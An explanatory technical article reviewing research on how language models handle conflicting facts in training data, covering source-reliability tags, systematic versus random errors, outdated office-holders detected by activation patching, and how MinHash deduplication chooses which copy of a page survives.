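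In the next stage, the model trained only on correct definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the tag affected how much the model used a definition rather than how well it had memorized the wording.

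Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. A tag that was right only half the time had no effect, and the effect grew as reliability rose. At 95% reliability, a false definition with the reliable tag influenced the model more than a true one with the unreliable tag. The test asked for the alias's real name, which only the definitions state directly, so this result may not show that trust in the tag overrode the several question-answer pairs that contradicted the false definition.

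Some results are hard to explain. When the researchers introduced a third tag in the second stage, the model answered the question about names better for that unfamiliar tag than for the reliable one. The model may therefore have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

After the first stage, training on a reliably tagged definition changed the model's weights in a direction more similar to that produced by training on the related questions. This may explain why training on the definition also helped with the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that training on small batches encourages this alignment. The effect weakened as they increased the batch size, but the model's general performance also fell, so the cause is uncertain. They also suggest that the model may have learned to treat the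 tags as meaning "true" and "false".

### When credentials made no difference

Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of a source hardly mattered. For each of several false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim. They also made versions of the documents that cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model adopted the false claims equally well whichever version it was trained on.

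Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it often also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Removing inconsistencies between the documents and stating the claim more directly helped much more.

These results are compatible with the experiments on named sources. In each of Slocum and colleagues' runs, all the documents had the same kind of credentials and none supported a rival version, so the model could not learn that one source was right more often than another. The results suggest that a prestigious name adds little on its own.

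How well a claim fit what the model had already learned made a bigger difference. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each of 24 false claims before fine-tuning. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how fully the model adopted the claims.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

A version can also be consistent in that it follows the same rule as many other statements. Krestnikov's mathematics experiments compared random mistakes with wrong solutions that all followed one false rule. On the aggregate share used to score the experiments, 50% means no preference.

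A model with 86 million weights gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when the alternatives were random errors. A second corpus, built with a different generator, gave 59.4%. When the alternatives followed the systematic false rule, the share stayed close to 50%, so the model did not favor correct solutions.

It's unclear how large a model must be for the effect to appear. On the first corpus, smaller models scored below 50% even against random errors, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. On the second corpus, a model with 12 million weights already reached 57.6%.

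Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in ordinary prose. In one set of Wikipedia paragraphs, he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

For Tarnbrook Pumps, ten pages with ten different misprints would resemble the random errors, while an outdated name copied onto sixty pages is closer to the systematic ones.

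One systematic rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct, was an exception. The 86-million-weight model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution over the one produced by this rule, and the smallest model assigned it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't yet clear which false rules will compete equally with the truth.

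Predictability also matters. In the test where a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, Krestnikov trained models of five sizes and used the same list of possible wrong answers to score both the digit pattern and random errors. The table shows the correct solution's share of the probability and includes the single false rule for comparison.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418M weights | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
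|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

At 474 million weights, making the errors predictable lowered the share from about 5 points above the baseline to 7 points below it. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 49%. Even with the one-digit pattern, the correct solution was more likely than the wrong answer that the pattern selected, with 65% of their combined probability. The aggregate share was low because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, which may mean only that it was less sure of the correct one.

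*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) offers some independent support. The researchers trained models on the models' own answers to addition problems, after replacing some answers with errors. Near misses, such as a final digit off by one, reduced accuracy on longer sums more than random numbers did. However, the experiment measured damage to a skill rather than competition between two versions, and the near misses were partly random.

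### What Krestnikov withdrew

The latest version of Krestnikov's paper no longer claims to have shown the explanation its title refers to. According to that explanation, training favors truth because a compact set of correct rules takes less information to store than a collection of unrelated mistakes. If so, a false rule that takes more information to describe should be at a greater disadvantage.

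Krestnikov tested this with false rules that contained between 1 and 64 stored constants. In the 86-million-weight model, the correct solution's share against the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of constants grew, which appeared to match the prediction. But its share against all the wrong answers the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The first share rose because the model hadn't fully learned the longer tables of constants and spread its probability over many of their entries, leaving less for the one wrong answer in the corpus.

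Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rule, that it appears at every model size, and that systematic errors push correct answers below chance. The below-chance result turned out to reflect the length of the answers. Compression remains a possible interpretation of the results, but he no longer presents it as a measured cause.

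### Is consistency just frequency counted over many facts?

A skeptic could object that consistency is only another form of repetition. Suppose a fictional Gazette and a fictional Directory each publish one page about every company in a region, and they always name different chief executives. Most of the companies also have ten unattributed pages, nine of which agree with the Gazette, but one company has only the two attributed pages. Counting the pages about that company gives a tie. But if the model counts how often unattributed pages agree with the Gazette across the other companies, frequency matching predicts that it will give the Gazette's version a probability of 90%.

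The experiments on named sources largely fit this account. When the other texts supported both sources equally, the preference vanished in Li and colleagues' study and shrank to 60% in *Taken out of context*. Counting could also explain the 92% score for an outlet that was right 75% of the time. A model that gave the outlet's version a 75% probability and always returned its most likely answer would match the outlet every time.

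Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two-stage result is harder to explain by frequency alone. Frequency explains why the model learned to treat the tags differently in the first stage. The second stage contained no questions about the new aliases, so using one kind of definition more than the other did not lower the training loss, but the model still treated the tags differently.

In the mathematics experiments, frequency alone correctly predicts a tie between the true rule and a single false one, because each accounts for half of the solutions. It doesn't predict the 59% share against random errors, since half of the solutions in that corpus were also correct. But that figure covers only the errors that Krestnikov's program could generate. If a model gave 50% of its probability to the correct solution, 35% to those errors and 15% to other wrong answers, the correct solution's share would also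 be 59% (50 divided by 85). Krestnikov's published figures don't rule this out.

### Against a larger number of copies

Models usually prefer a systematic error once it outnumbers the truth. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs.

Random errors were less effective even when they outnumbered correct solutions. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on corpora in which each problem had one correct solution and one, two or four different wrong ones.

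| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct solution had more probability than its frequency predicts, but it also appeared at least as often as any single wrong one. A fact with one correct value and many different typos might benefit in the same way. The name Owen Tait would not, because the pages that name Ruth Marsh agree with one another.

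None of these training experiments directly set one text from a trusted source against several from a distrusted one. In the closest test, Schuster and colleagues gave models a prompt with conflicting tables from a government agency and a social media user. Repeating the user's table once shifted the probabilities toward it by 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models then preferred the user's version. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the probabilities by only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's version. Repeating the text therefore mattered more than adding a source. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore their original preference for the government's table.

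Repetition and source may affect a model differently in training than in a prompt, but the prompt experiment gives no reason to expect that a reputable source would outweigh many copies.

### From fine-tuning to full pre-training

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their explanation in pre-training, which would have cost too much. Their fine-tuning data also made the task unusually easy, because it clearly labeled two groups of sources and covered the same biographies several times. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, pre-training text comes in no particular order and without source information, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. That is especially difficult with near-duplicates, because an outdated mirror of an encyclopedia article has the same style as the current page.

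The preference for newspapers grew with model size, and the effect of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags first became noticeable at a billion weights, which suggests that larger models would show both effects more strongly. But the tags had less effect with larger batches, and developers usually pre-train on far larger batches than they use for fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker in pre-training.

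Krestnikov trained his models from scratch, so his results don't depend on earlier training. But the largest had 3.08 billion weights and completed less than half a pass through its corpus. The architecture may also matter. Against random errors, an older design with 413 million weights reached a share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of almost the same size.

The subject matter is a bigger obstacle. A model that has learned the rules of mathematics can solve new problems, and each correct solution it trains on reinforces those rules, whereas no rule determines who runs Tarnbrook Pumps. Krestnikov's Wikipedia test involved names, but only its systematic substitutions gave an interpretable result, because he couldn't list every paragraph that random substitution might have produced. It is therefore unknown whether scattered errors about names, dates and offices lose probability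 as scattered errors in arithmetic appear to.

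## Is the losing version still stored in the model?

Suppose a model always names Ruth Marsh as the chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps. It may have stored nothing about her successor, Owen Tait, or it may have stored both names but assign Marsh a higher probability. A user can't tell these cases apart. If the model has stored Tait's name, a different question may be enough to retrieve it, but otherwise the model has to get the name from new text.

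### Missing, or stored and outscored

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by testing 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts, each with a single answer. A fact counted as encoded if the model usually supplied the answer when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model also usually answered four separate questions about it, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't know directly.

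*Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but didn't write it once in 1,000 attempts. A model can also keep traces of a fact it can no longer state. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, such facts kept much of their gain in log-probability.

A model's failure to mention Tait is therefore weak evidence that it never learned the name. But Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time, so their results don't show how often a model stores one answer but gives a conflicting one.

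### 8,746 changes of office-holder

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* examines this question using 8,746 handovers from Wikidata that took place between 2010 and 2024. They cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each record names an office-holder and their successor. Automatic checks required the predecessor to have served at least 180 days and the successor to have taken over within about 60 days of the predecessor's departure.

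The researchers tested four open base models: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Mistral with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They scored both names after an undated question, such as "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?", and again after a dated one that began "As of" and gave a time in the newer holder's term. A record counts as a conflict if it meets two conditions:

$$P(\text{old} \mid \text{undated}) > P(\text{new} \mid \text{undated})$$

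$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{dated}) \gg P(\text{old} \mid \text{dated})$$

The second line requires a much higher probability, but the researchers counted any record in which the newer name scored higher. They averaged each name's score over its tokens, which can favor longer names.

One unfamiliar name can outscore another by chance, so the researchers added a filter for recoverable knowledge. A record passes if the tokens of the newer name have an average log-probability of at least −3 after the dated question, or about 5% per token.

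| Model | Older name ahead, undated | Older name ahead, dated | Conflicts, all records | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 52.5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 52.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 50.3% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 49.5% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

A model that knew nothing about either person would put the older name ahead about 50% of the time, so the first column doesn't show that models hold outdated beliefs about half of all offices.

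The change between the first two columns is small because some records switched the wrong way. In Llama, the dated question moved the newer name ahead in 7.3% of records, but the older name's overall lead fell by only 4.5 points. The date must therefore have moved the older name ahead in about 2.8% of records, even though it pointed to the newer one. The same arithmetic for the smallest model gives 2.4% in the right direction and 1.9% in the wrong one, so many of that model's apparent conflicts could be noise. The filter removed about half of them, compared with about 7% of Llama's.

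The filter is still lenient. A three-token name can pass with a total probability of about 1 in 8,000 (5% for each token). If the last two tokens are nearly certain once the first has appeared, as with a famous person's surname, the name can pass even if the model barely connects that person with the office.

### What the 61–81% is a percentage of

The researchers then tried a second dated wording on the conflicts that had passed the filter, putting "In" and the year before the ordinary question. The newer name overtook the older one in 61% of cases for the smallest model and 78–81% for the other three. Instructing the models to answer with the most up-to-date fact, without giving a year, worked in only 15–42% of cases.

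The 61–81% figures come only from cases where one question that included a date had already put the newer name ahead. They measure how often a second wording with a date also works in those cases, not how often adding a date corrects an outdated answer.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Records with the older name ahead | about 4,640 | about 4,720 |
| Conflicts that passed the filter | 101 | 596 |
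| Newer name ahead after the second dated wording | 62 | 480 |

In Llama, the second wording is known to have worked in about 10% of the cases where the older name led, and in the smallest model in just over 1%. It might have worked in others, but the researchers tried it only on the selected conflicts. The experiment is evidence that some outdated answers coexist with a stored newer one. For most of the cases where the older name led, it doesn't show whether the newer name was missing, too weak to pass the filter, or stored in a form that a date doesn't bring out.

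"Recovered" also means only that the newer name scored higher than the older one. When the researchers let the models write freely, the newer name appeared in just 1–15% of the answers to date-prefixed questions. Many answers, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President," named no one. Base models have no training in answering questions, which probably explains part of the low rate.

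The undated question is also a problem because the newer name isn't always current. One record covers the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. A model that knows about later presidents can still count as preferring an outdated answer if it ranks Sarkozy above Hollande.

It is also unclear which year a model takes "is" to refer to. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told chat models that it was a different year. When asked for the current year, the models gave the one they had been told in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by their choice of verb tense changed to match in only 1.7%. A date in the prompt may therefore change a model's answer about the year without changing what it otherwise treats as the present.

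### How activation patching works

Prompting can reveal a stored answer, but it doesn't show where in the model the choice between two answers happens. Researchers study that by intervening in the model's computation.

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called its activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while feed-forward blocks transform each token's activations separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations after the final layer.

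Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general procedure, which would work like this for Tarnbrook Pumps:

1. Choose two prompts that lead to different answers. "As of 2024, who was the chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps?" leads to Tait, and "Who is the chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps?" leads to Marsh.
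2. Run the model on the dated question and save the last token's activations at one layer, say layer 20.
3. Run the model on the undated question, but when it reaches layer 20, replace the last token's activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, then score Tait and Marsh.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for many facts.

If Tait now scores higher than Marsh, the copied activations were sufficient to change the answer. To test whether they are also necessary, researchers copy activations in the opposite direction, from the undated run into the dated one, and check whether Tait loses the lead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the outcome can also depend on technical choices, such as how researchers score the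 answers.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* ran the sufficiency test on its conflicts. At the best layer, patching put the newer name ahead in 72% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 82–85% for the other three. The best layer was the 24th of 28 in both Qwen models, the 31st of 32 in Mistral and the last in Llama. Patching at several neighboring layers worked almost as well, but patching in the first 60% of layers had almost no effect.

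Patching at the last token would favor the upper layers wherever the facts were stored, so this experiment doesn't show that models store the preference for an outdated answer there. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, activations copied from a late layer already contain the results of every earlier layer. In Llama, the patch replaced the numbers from which the model predicts the first token of the name. In the early layers, the last token may not yet have received the information about the company or the date, which would leave little to copy.

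### Pushing the activations in one direction

The researchers also tried a smaller intervention. For each kind of office, they averaged the difference between the model's activations after dated questions and after undated ones, then added a multiple of that average to the activations of an undated question. As a control, they added a random list of numbers with the same overall magnitude.

| Model | Newer name ahead: dated direction | Newer name ahead: random direction |
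|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% |

In the two Qwen models, pushing along the dated direction clearly reversed more preferences than a random push did. The advantage was only 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. A random push also reversed about a fifth to a third of the preferences, which suggests that the older name often led by a narrow margin and that some of these "conflicts" may be close to ties.

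The random directions are a control for this edit, not for the patching. The edit doesn't reveal a location either, because on separate test cases it worked at least as well in an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, as in the layer where patching worked best.

*Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identifies a few attention heads that matter for questions that specify a year but hardly at all for facts that don't change. In Llama-2-7B, the main ones were in layers 15 and 18 of 32, near the middle of the network. Switching them off lowered the average probability of the right answer for a given year from 29.7% to 25.6%, while the figure for unchanging facts went from 61.8% to 61.7%. The drop for dated questions is small, so other components must also help to connect a year with an answer.

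### Finding a conflict without knowing the answer

All these recovery rates depend on the researchers knowing which records were conflicts. To test whether a program could identify the conflicts, they trained a classifier on the model's activations after the undated question. On offices it hadn't trained on, the classifier's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random conflict above a random non-conflict) was 0.47 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers applied their edit only to the questions the classifier flagged, they recovered 3–8% of the conflicts, compared with 32–54% when they applied it to every known conflict.

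Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues had far more success with a related task in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026). Their classifier detected whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 across six chat models. Methods based on the model's uncertainty stayed near chance. They also gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions, and the classifier responded to the model whose training had ended before the change.

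This classifier detects outdated knowledge, but when a fact changed after the cutoff, the model usually hasn't stored the newer answer. The classifier therefore doesn't show that anyone can detect a model that has stored both Marsh and Tait.

### Two biographies of one person

For real office-holders, researchers have to infer from the model's output that it has stored both names. Pham and colleagues created the conflict themselves, using their paired biographies of invented people. The models trained on both biographies became less certain in the last layers, from layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, while the copies trained without the conflict did not.

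Overall, the models gave each version about equally often, as frequency matching predicts for two biographies with equal exposure. For any one person, though, GPT-2 XL usually favored one version, and the probabilities of the two versions differed by 27 percentage points on average. If the two versions together had nearly all the probability, the losing one typically had about 37%.

Pham and colleagues then tried to get the model to answer with the first biography's version instead of the second's. In one test, they copied the output of a whole attention layer from the conflict-free model into the conflicted one. In another, they found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the losing answer and multiplied their output by five. They repeated both tests with real facts from DynamicQA.

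| Model | Copying one layer: invented people | Copying one layer: real facts | Amplifying 30 heads: invented people | Amplifying 30 heads: real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

The amplification results are better evidence than the copied activations that the losing version is still stored. Activations copied from another model may already contain the answer, whereas amplification uses only what the conflicted model computes. Switching off the 30 heads that contributed most to the winning answer also uses nothing from another model, and it changed the answer in 42–65% of cases for invented people and 33–52% for real facts.

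However, a fivefold increase is a strong intervention and might promote almost any answer. Pham and colleagues compared their chosen heads with random ones in the copying test, and the random heads did worse. But they didn't amplify the heads that favor a third university, which neither biography mentions. Doing so would show how much of the effect comes from the amplification alone.

Both interventions worked less well on real facts in all four models. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already seen the real names in many other contexts, which leaves fewer heads that support only one answer. Such heads were 1.3 to 2 times as common for invented people. The conflicts over real facts were also partly artificial, because the researchers had trained the models on DynamicQA passages altered to give the false answer. Conflicts that arise entirely from ordinary web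 text could be even harder to reverse.

Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. They selected the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases for invented people, but patching these flipped at most 29% of the answers about real facts. They suggest that a model retrieves each version through a separate pathway and gives whichever answer has the stronger signal. They don't rule out a general mechanism that their method missed.

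### Why both studies point to the last layers

Both studies intervened at the last token of the prompt and found their strongest effects near the end of the network. An older experiment shows why effects there are hard to interpret. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the name of the subject in a prompt so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the original activations one at a time. They found strong effects in the last layers at the last token, which they called unsurprising because this point comes immediately before the prediction.

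Meng and colleagues' new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, scrambling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activations at layer 15 of this site alone recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect. They proposed that these blocks retrieve the fact and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the last token of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

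On this account, the middle layers would retrieve both Marsh and Tait while the model processes the name Tarnbrook Pumps. The competition between them would be visible only once attention brought both names to the end of the question. Pham and colleagues, who also studied GPT-2 XL, found that uncertainty rises late, which fits this account. It also fits their own interpretation, that the model settles on an answer early and the rival answer enters only in the last layers. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they left feed-forward blocks largely unexamined and their technique for reading predictions from intermediate layers is less reliable early in the network. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* doesn't separate attention from feed-forward blocks either.

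Experiments on edited models offer some further support for the idea that the old and new versions compete in the later layers. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, changed the weights of Llama-3-8B so that it gave a new answer to a question. When they then put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the same question, the model returned to the old answer in 35–73% of cases, depending on the editing method. Attention heads in the later layers carried the old answer. But the prompt contained the old answer's name, so these heads may have copied it from there rather than retrieved it from the weights.

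### How the conflict got there

Neither study traces a conflict back to the documents that caused it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* suggests that older names may have an advantage because they appear more often in training text, but it doesn't count mentions. Its indirect evidence is that conflicts were most common for heads of state and, in the three larger models, for handovers in 2020 and 2021. That would make sense if conflicts occur when there is enough text about the newer holder for the model to store the name, but not enough for that name to outrank the older one.

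Of the 1,287 records that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, about 37% of Mistral's total. The two Qwen models, which have the same architecture and training data, shared 38, about 18% of the smaller model's total. Training on the same text therefore doesn't guarantee the same conflicts, though the smaller Qwen model's results are the noisiest.

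Pham and colleagues know exactly which documents caused their conflicts, but they added them by further training an existing model. They trained GPT-2 XL, for example, with 40 passes over a small set of biographies. In pre-training, the pages that name Marsh and those that name Tait would differ in number and could be separated by billions of tokens of unrelated text. Neither experiment varied the number or order of the documents, so neither shows which of these would make the model favor Marsh, or how much training on Tait's pages it would take to make the model favor Tait instead.

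## How does deduplication decide which copy to keep?

Before training a model, developers remove repeated text, often reducing a whole group of near-duplicates to one page. The model therefore trains on fewer pages that name Ruth Marsh or Owen Tait than the web contains. Deduplication programs compare wording and have no information about which name is correct, so the name that survives can depend on the length of the page, the order of processing or the date of a crawl.

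### Exact copies

The simplest method computes a hash of each document, a short code derived from its text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one, so a program can find copies by grouping matching hashes instead of comparing documents. *Olmo 3* used 128-bit hashes, long enough that different documents almost never share one. It removed copies within each of its 104 web crawls, then across all the crawls together, and kept an arbitrary copy each time. The first pass removed 24% of the documents and the second another 43%, so most of the surplus copies came from different crawls.

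Exact hashing keeps one copy of each version, so it doesn't choose between them, but it erases how often each one appeared. If the 100 Tarnbrook pages differ only in the name and are split 60 to 30 to 10 between Marsh, Tait and the misprint "Ruth March", one page for each name remains.

Copies on different sites often have different headers or footers as well. If every Tarnbrook page has a different footer, exact hashing removes none of the pages.

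### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

After exact hashing, the Olmo 3 web collection still had 12.7 billion documents, which form about 80 billion billion pairs, too many to compare. MinHash combined with locality-sensitive hashing skips nearly all the pairs that have little in common. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), this combination is by far the most popular way to deduplicate text for language models.

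Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used a typical version to merge existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. It works as follows:

1. **Sequences.** The program turns each document into a set of short overlapping sequences. With five-word sequences, "The chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps is Ruth Marsh" gives "The chief executive of Tarnbrook", "chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps" and three more. Alrashed and Orabona used sequences of five characters instead.
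2. **Signature.** A hash function converts every sequence to a number, and the program records only the smallest. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 recorded numbers are the document's signature.
3. **Bands.** The program divides the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 8 numbers match in at least one band.
4. **Check.** The program estimates the similarity of each candidate pair from the share of the 112 numbers that match, and discards pairs below 0.8.
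5. **Clusters.** It joins the remaining pairs into clusters.
6. **Survivor.** It keeps one document from each cluster.

The similarity in question is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Signatures work because every sequence that occurs in either document is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two documents record the same number if the sequence with the smallest hash is in both, and different numbers otherwise. The chance of a match at any position in the signature is therefore s, the fraction of sequences in either document that occur in both.

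All 8 numbers in a band match with probability s⁸, so the chance that at least one of the 14 bands matches is

$$P(\text{candidates}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

| Similarity | Chance of becoming candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

### What one changed word does to the similarity

Suppose two copies of a 500-word article differ in one word near the middle, "Marsh" in one and "March" in the other. Each copy has 496 five-word sequences (assuming none repeats), and five of them contain the changed word. The copies share the other 491, so together they have 501 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 491/501, or 0.98, so the program is practically certain to merge them.

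The same change in a 30-word text affects five of only 26 sequences. The two versions share 21 of the 31 sequences they contain between them, a similarity of 0.68, which is below the threshold, so deduplication keeps both. Replacing "Ruth Marsh" with "Owen Tait" changes two words and affects six sequences, which gives a similarity of 0.98 for the article and 0.63 for the short text.

For a text of n words and sequences of k words, changing one word in the middle gives

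$$s = \frac{n - 2k + 1}{n + 1}$$

The similarity reaches 0.8 when n is 10k − 1, which is 49 words for five-word sequences. A program with these settings would reduce conflicting copies of an encyclopedia article to one version but keep conflicting copies of a photo caption. If the changed word is the last in the 30-word text, though, it affects only one sequence, so the similarity rises to 0.93 and the program keeps only one version.

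Developers use sequences of different lengths, which moves the dividing line.

| Sequence length | Similarity, 500-word text | Similarity, 30-word text | Shortest text that reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 0.99 | 0.81 | 29 words |
| 5 words | 0.98 | 0.68 | 49 words |
| 13 words | 0.95 | 0.16 | 129 words |

Comparing sequences of characters makes short texts look more alike. A 30-word text has about 180 characters, and "Marsh" and "March" differ in only one of them. With the five-character sequences that Alrashed and Orabona used, the similarity is about 0.94 for the misprint and 0.86 for Tait, so the program would merge even these short texts.

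Without the final check, the program would merge every candidate pair, and two texts with a similarity of 0.68 have a 47% chance of becoming candidates. *Olmo 3* leaves out an exhaustive check of this kind for academic PDFs but includes one for web pages. For web pages, it finds candidates using five-token sequences and 26 bands of 11 numbers, then compares them using three-token sequences. If each word is one token, the 30-word texts with a one-word difference would become candidates in about three out of ten runs with different hash functions. They score 0.81 in the comparison, so those runs would merge them if the threshold there is also 0.8 (*Olmo 3* gives that figure only for the first step).

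All these calculations depend only on the number and position of the changed words, so replacing a chief executive's name lowers the similarity no more than replacing an adjective.

### How pairs become clusters

In an example from the documentation for Cerebras' *Data deduplication pipeline*, document A is paired with B, C and E. The program puts all four in one cluster and keeps one, although it never matched B with C or E.

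A cluster can therefore contain documents that are not near-duplicates of each other, and whether an old version survives alongside a new one can depend on a third document. Suppose editors change eight scattered words in a 500-word article between 2019 and 2021, and another eight by 2024. Each version has a similarity of 0.85 with the next, but the first and last have a similarity of only 0.72. If the corpus contains all three, the 2021 version links the other two, and only one of the three survives. If the crawlers missed the 2021 version, both the 2019 and 2024 versions survive.

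For clusters of 500 or more documents, the Olmo 3 developers ran MinHash again with stricter settings, using 200 bands of 31 numbers. With these settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has only an 18% chance of matching, while a pair at 0.9 is still almost certain to match. This breaks up some chains of loosely similar documents, but conflicting versions of a long page are so similar that they would stay together.

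### Which document survives

Developers often describe how they find near-duplicates in more detail than how they choose which copy to keep. Cerebras, for example, sets a default similarity threshold of 0.8 but says only that the user should keep one document. Three other web corpora have documented rules. In *WanJuan-CC*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) processed about 68 billion English documents and gave priority to the newest crawls, but they don't report their similarity threshold. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) marked exact copies in RedPajama-V2, a collection of more than 100 billion documents, by working from the newest crawl to the oldest. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) kept one document per cluster from a Portuguese web archive and recorded each cluster's size.

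| Corpus | Document kept | Where the program looks for copies |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, exact copies | Arbitrary | Each crawl, then all crawls |
| *Olmo 3*, near-duplicates | Newest crawl date | Each of 32 shards |
| Alrashed and Orabona | First processed | All source corpora in one language |
| Jin and colleagues | Newest crawl | Across crawls |
| Weber and colleagues, exact copies | Newest crawl | All 84 crawls |
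| Vinagre and colleagues | One per cluster, random by default in their software | Each collection, then all collections |

If deduplication keeps one page at random from a cluster of all 100 Tarnbrook pages, that page has a 60% chance of naming Marsh, a 30% chance of naming Tait and a 10% chance of containing the misprint. Over thousands of such clusters, the surviving pages would roughly reproduce the proportions on the web, but the corpus would contain only one name for each company.

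Alrashed and Orabona keep the first document processed in each cluster because this makes the result reproducible. The surviving version then depends on which source corpus is processed first. The rule also makes it harder to interpret their figures for how much of each source survived, which range from 53% to 98.5% in Arabic. Alrashed and Orabona interpret a high figure as a sign of unique content, but a source processed early would also have a high figure, because its documents would be kept in most of the clusters they share with other sources.

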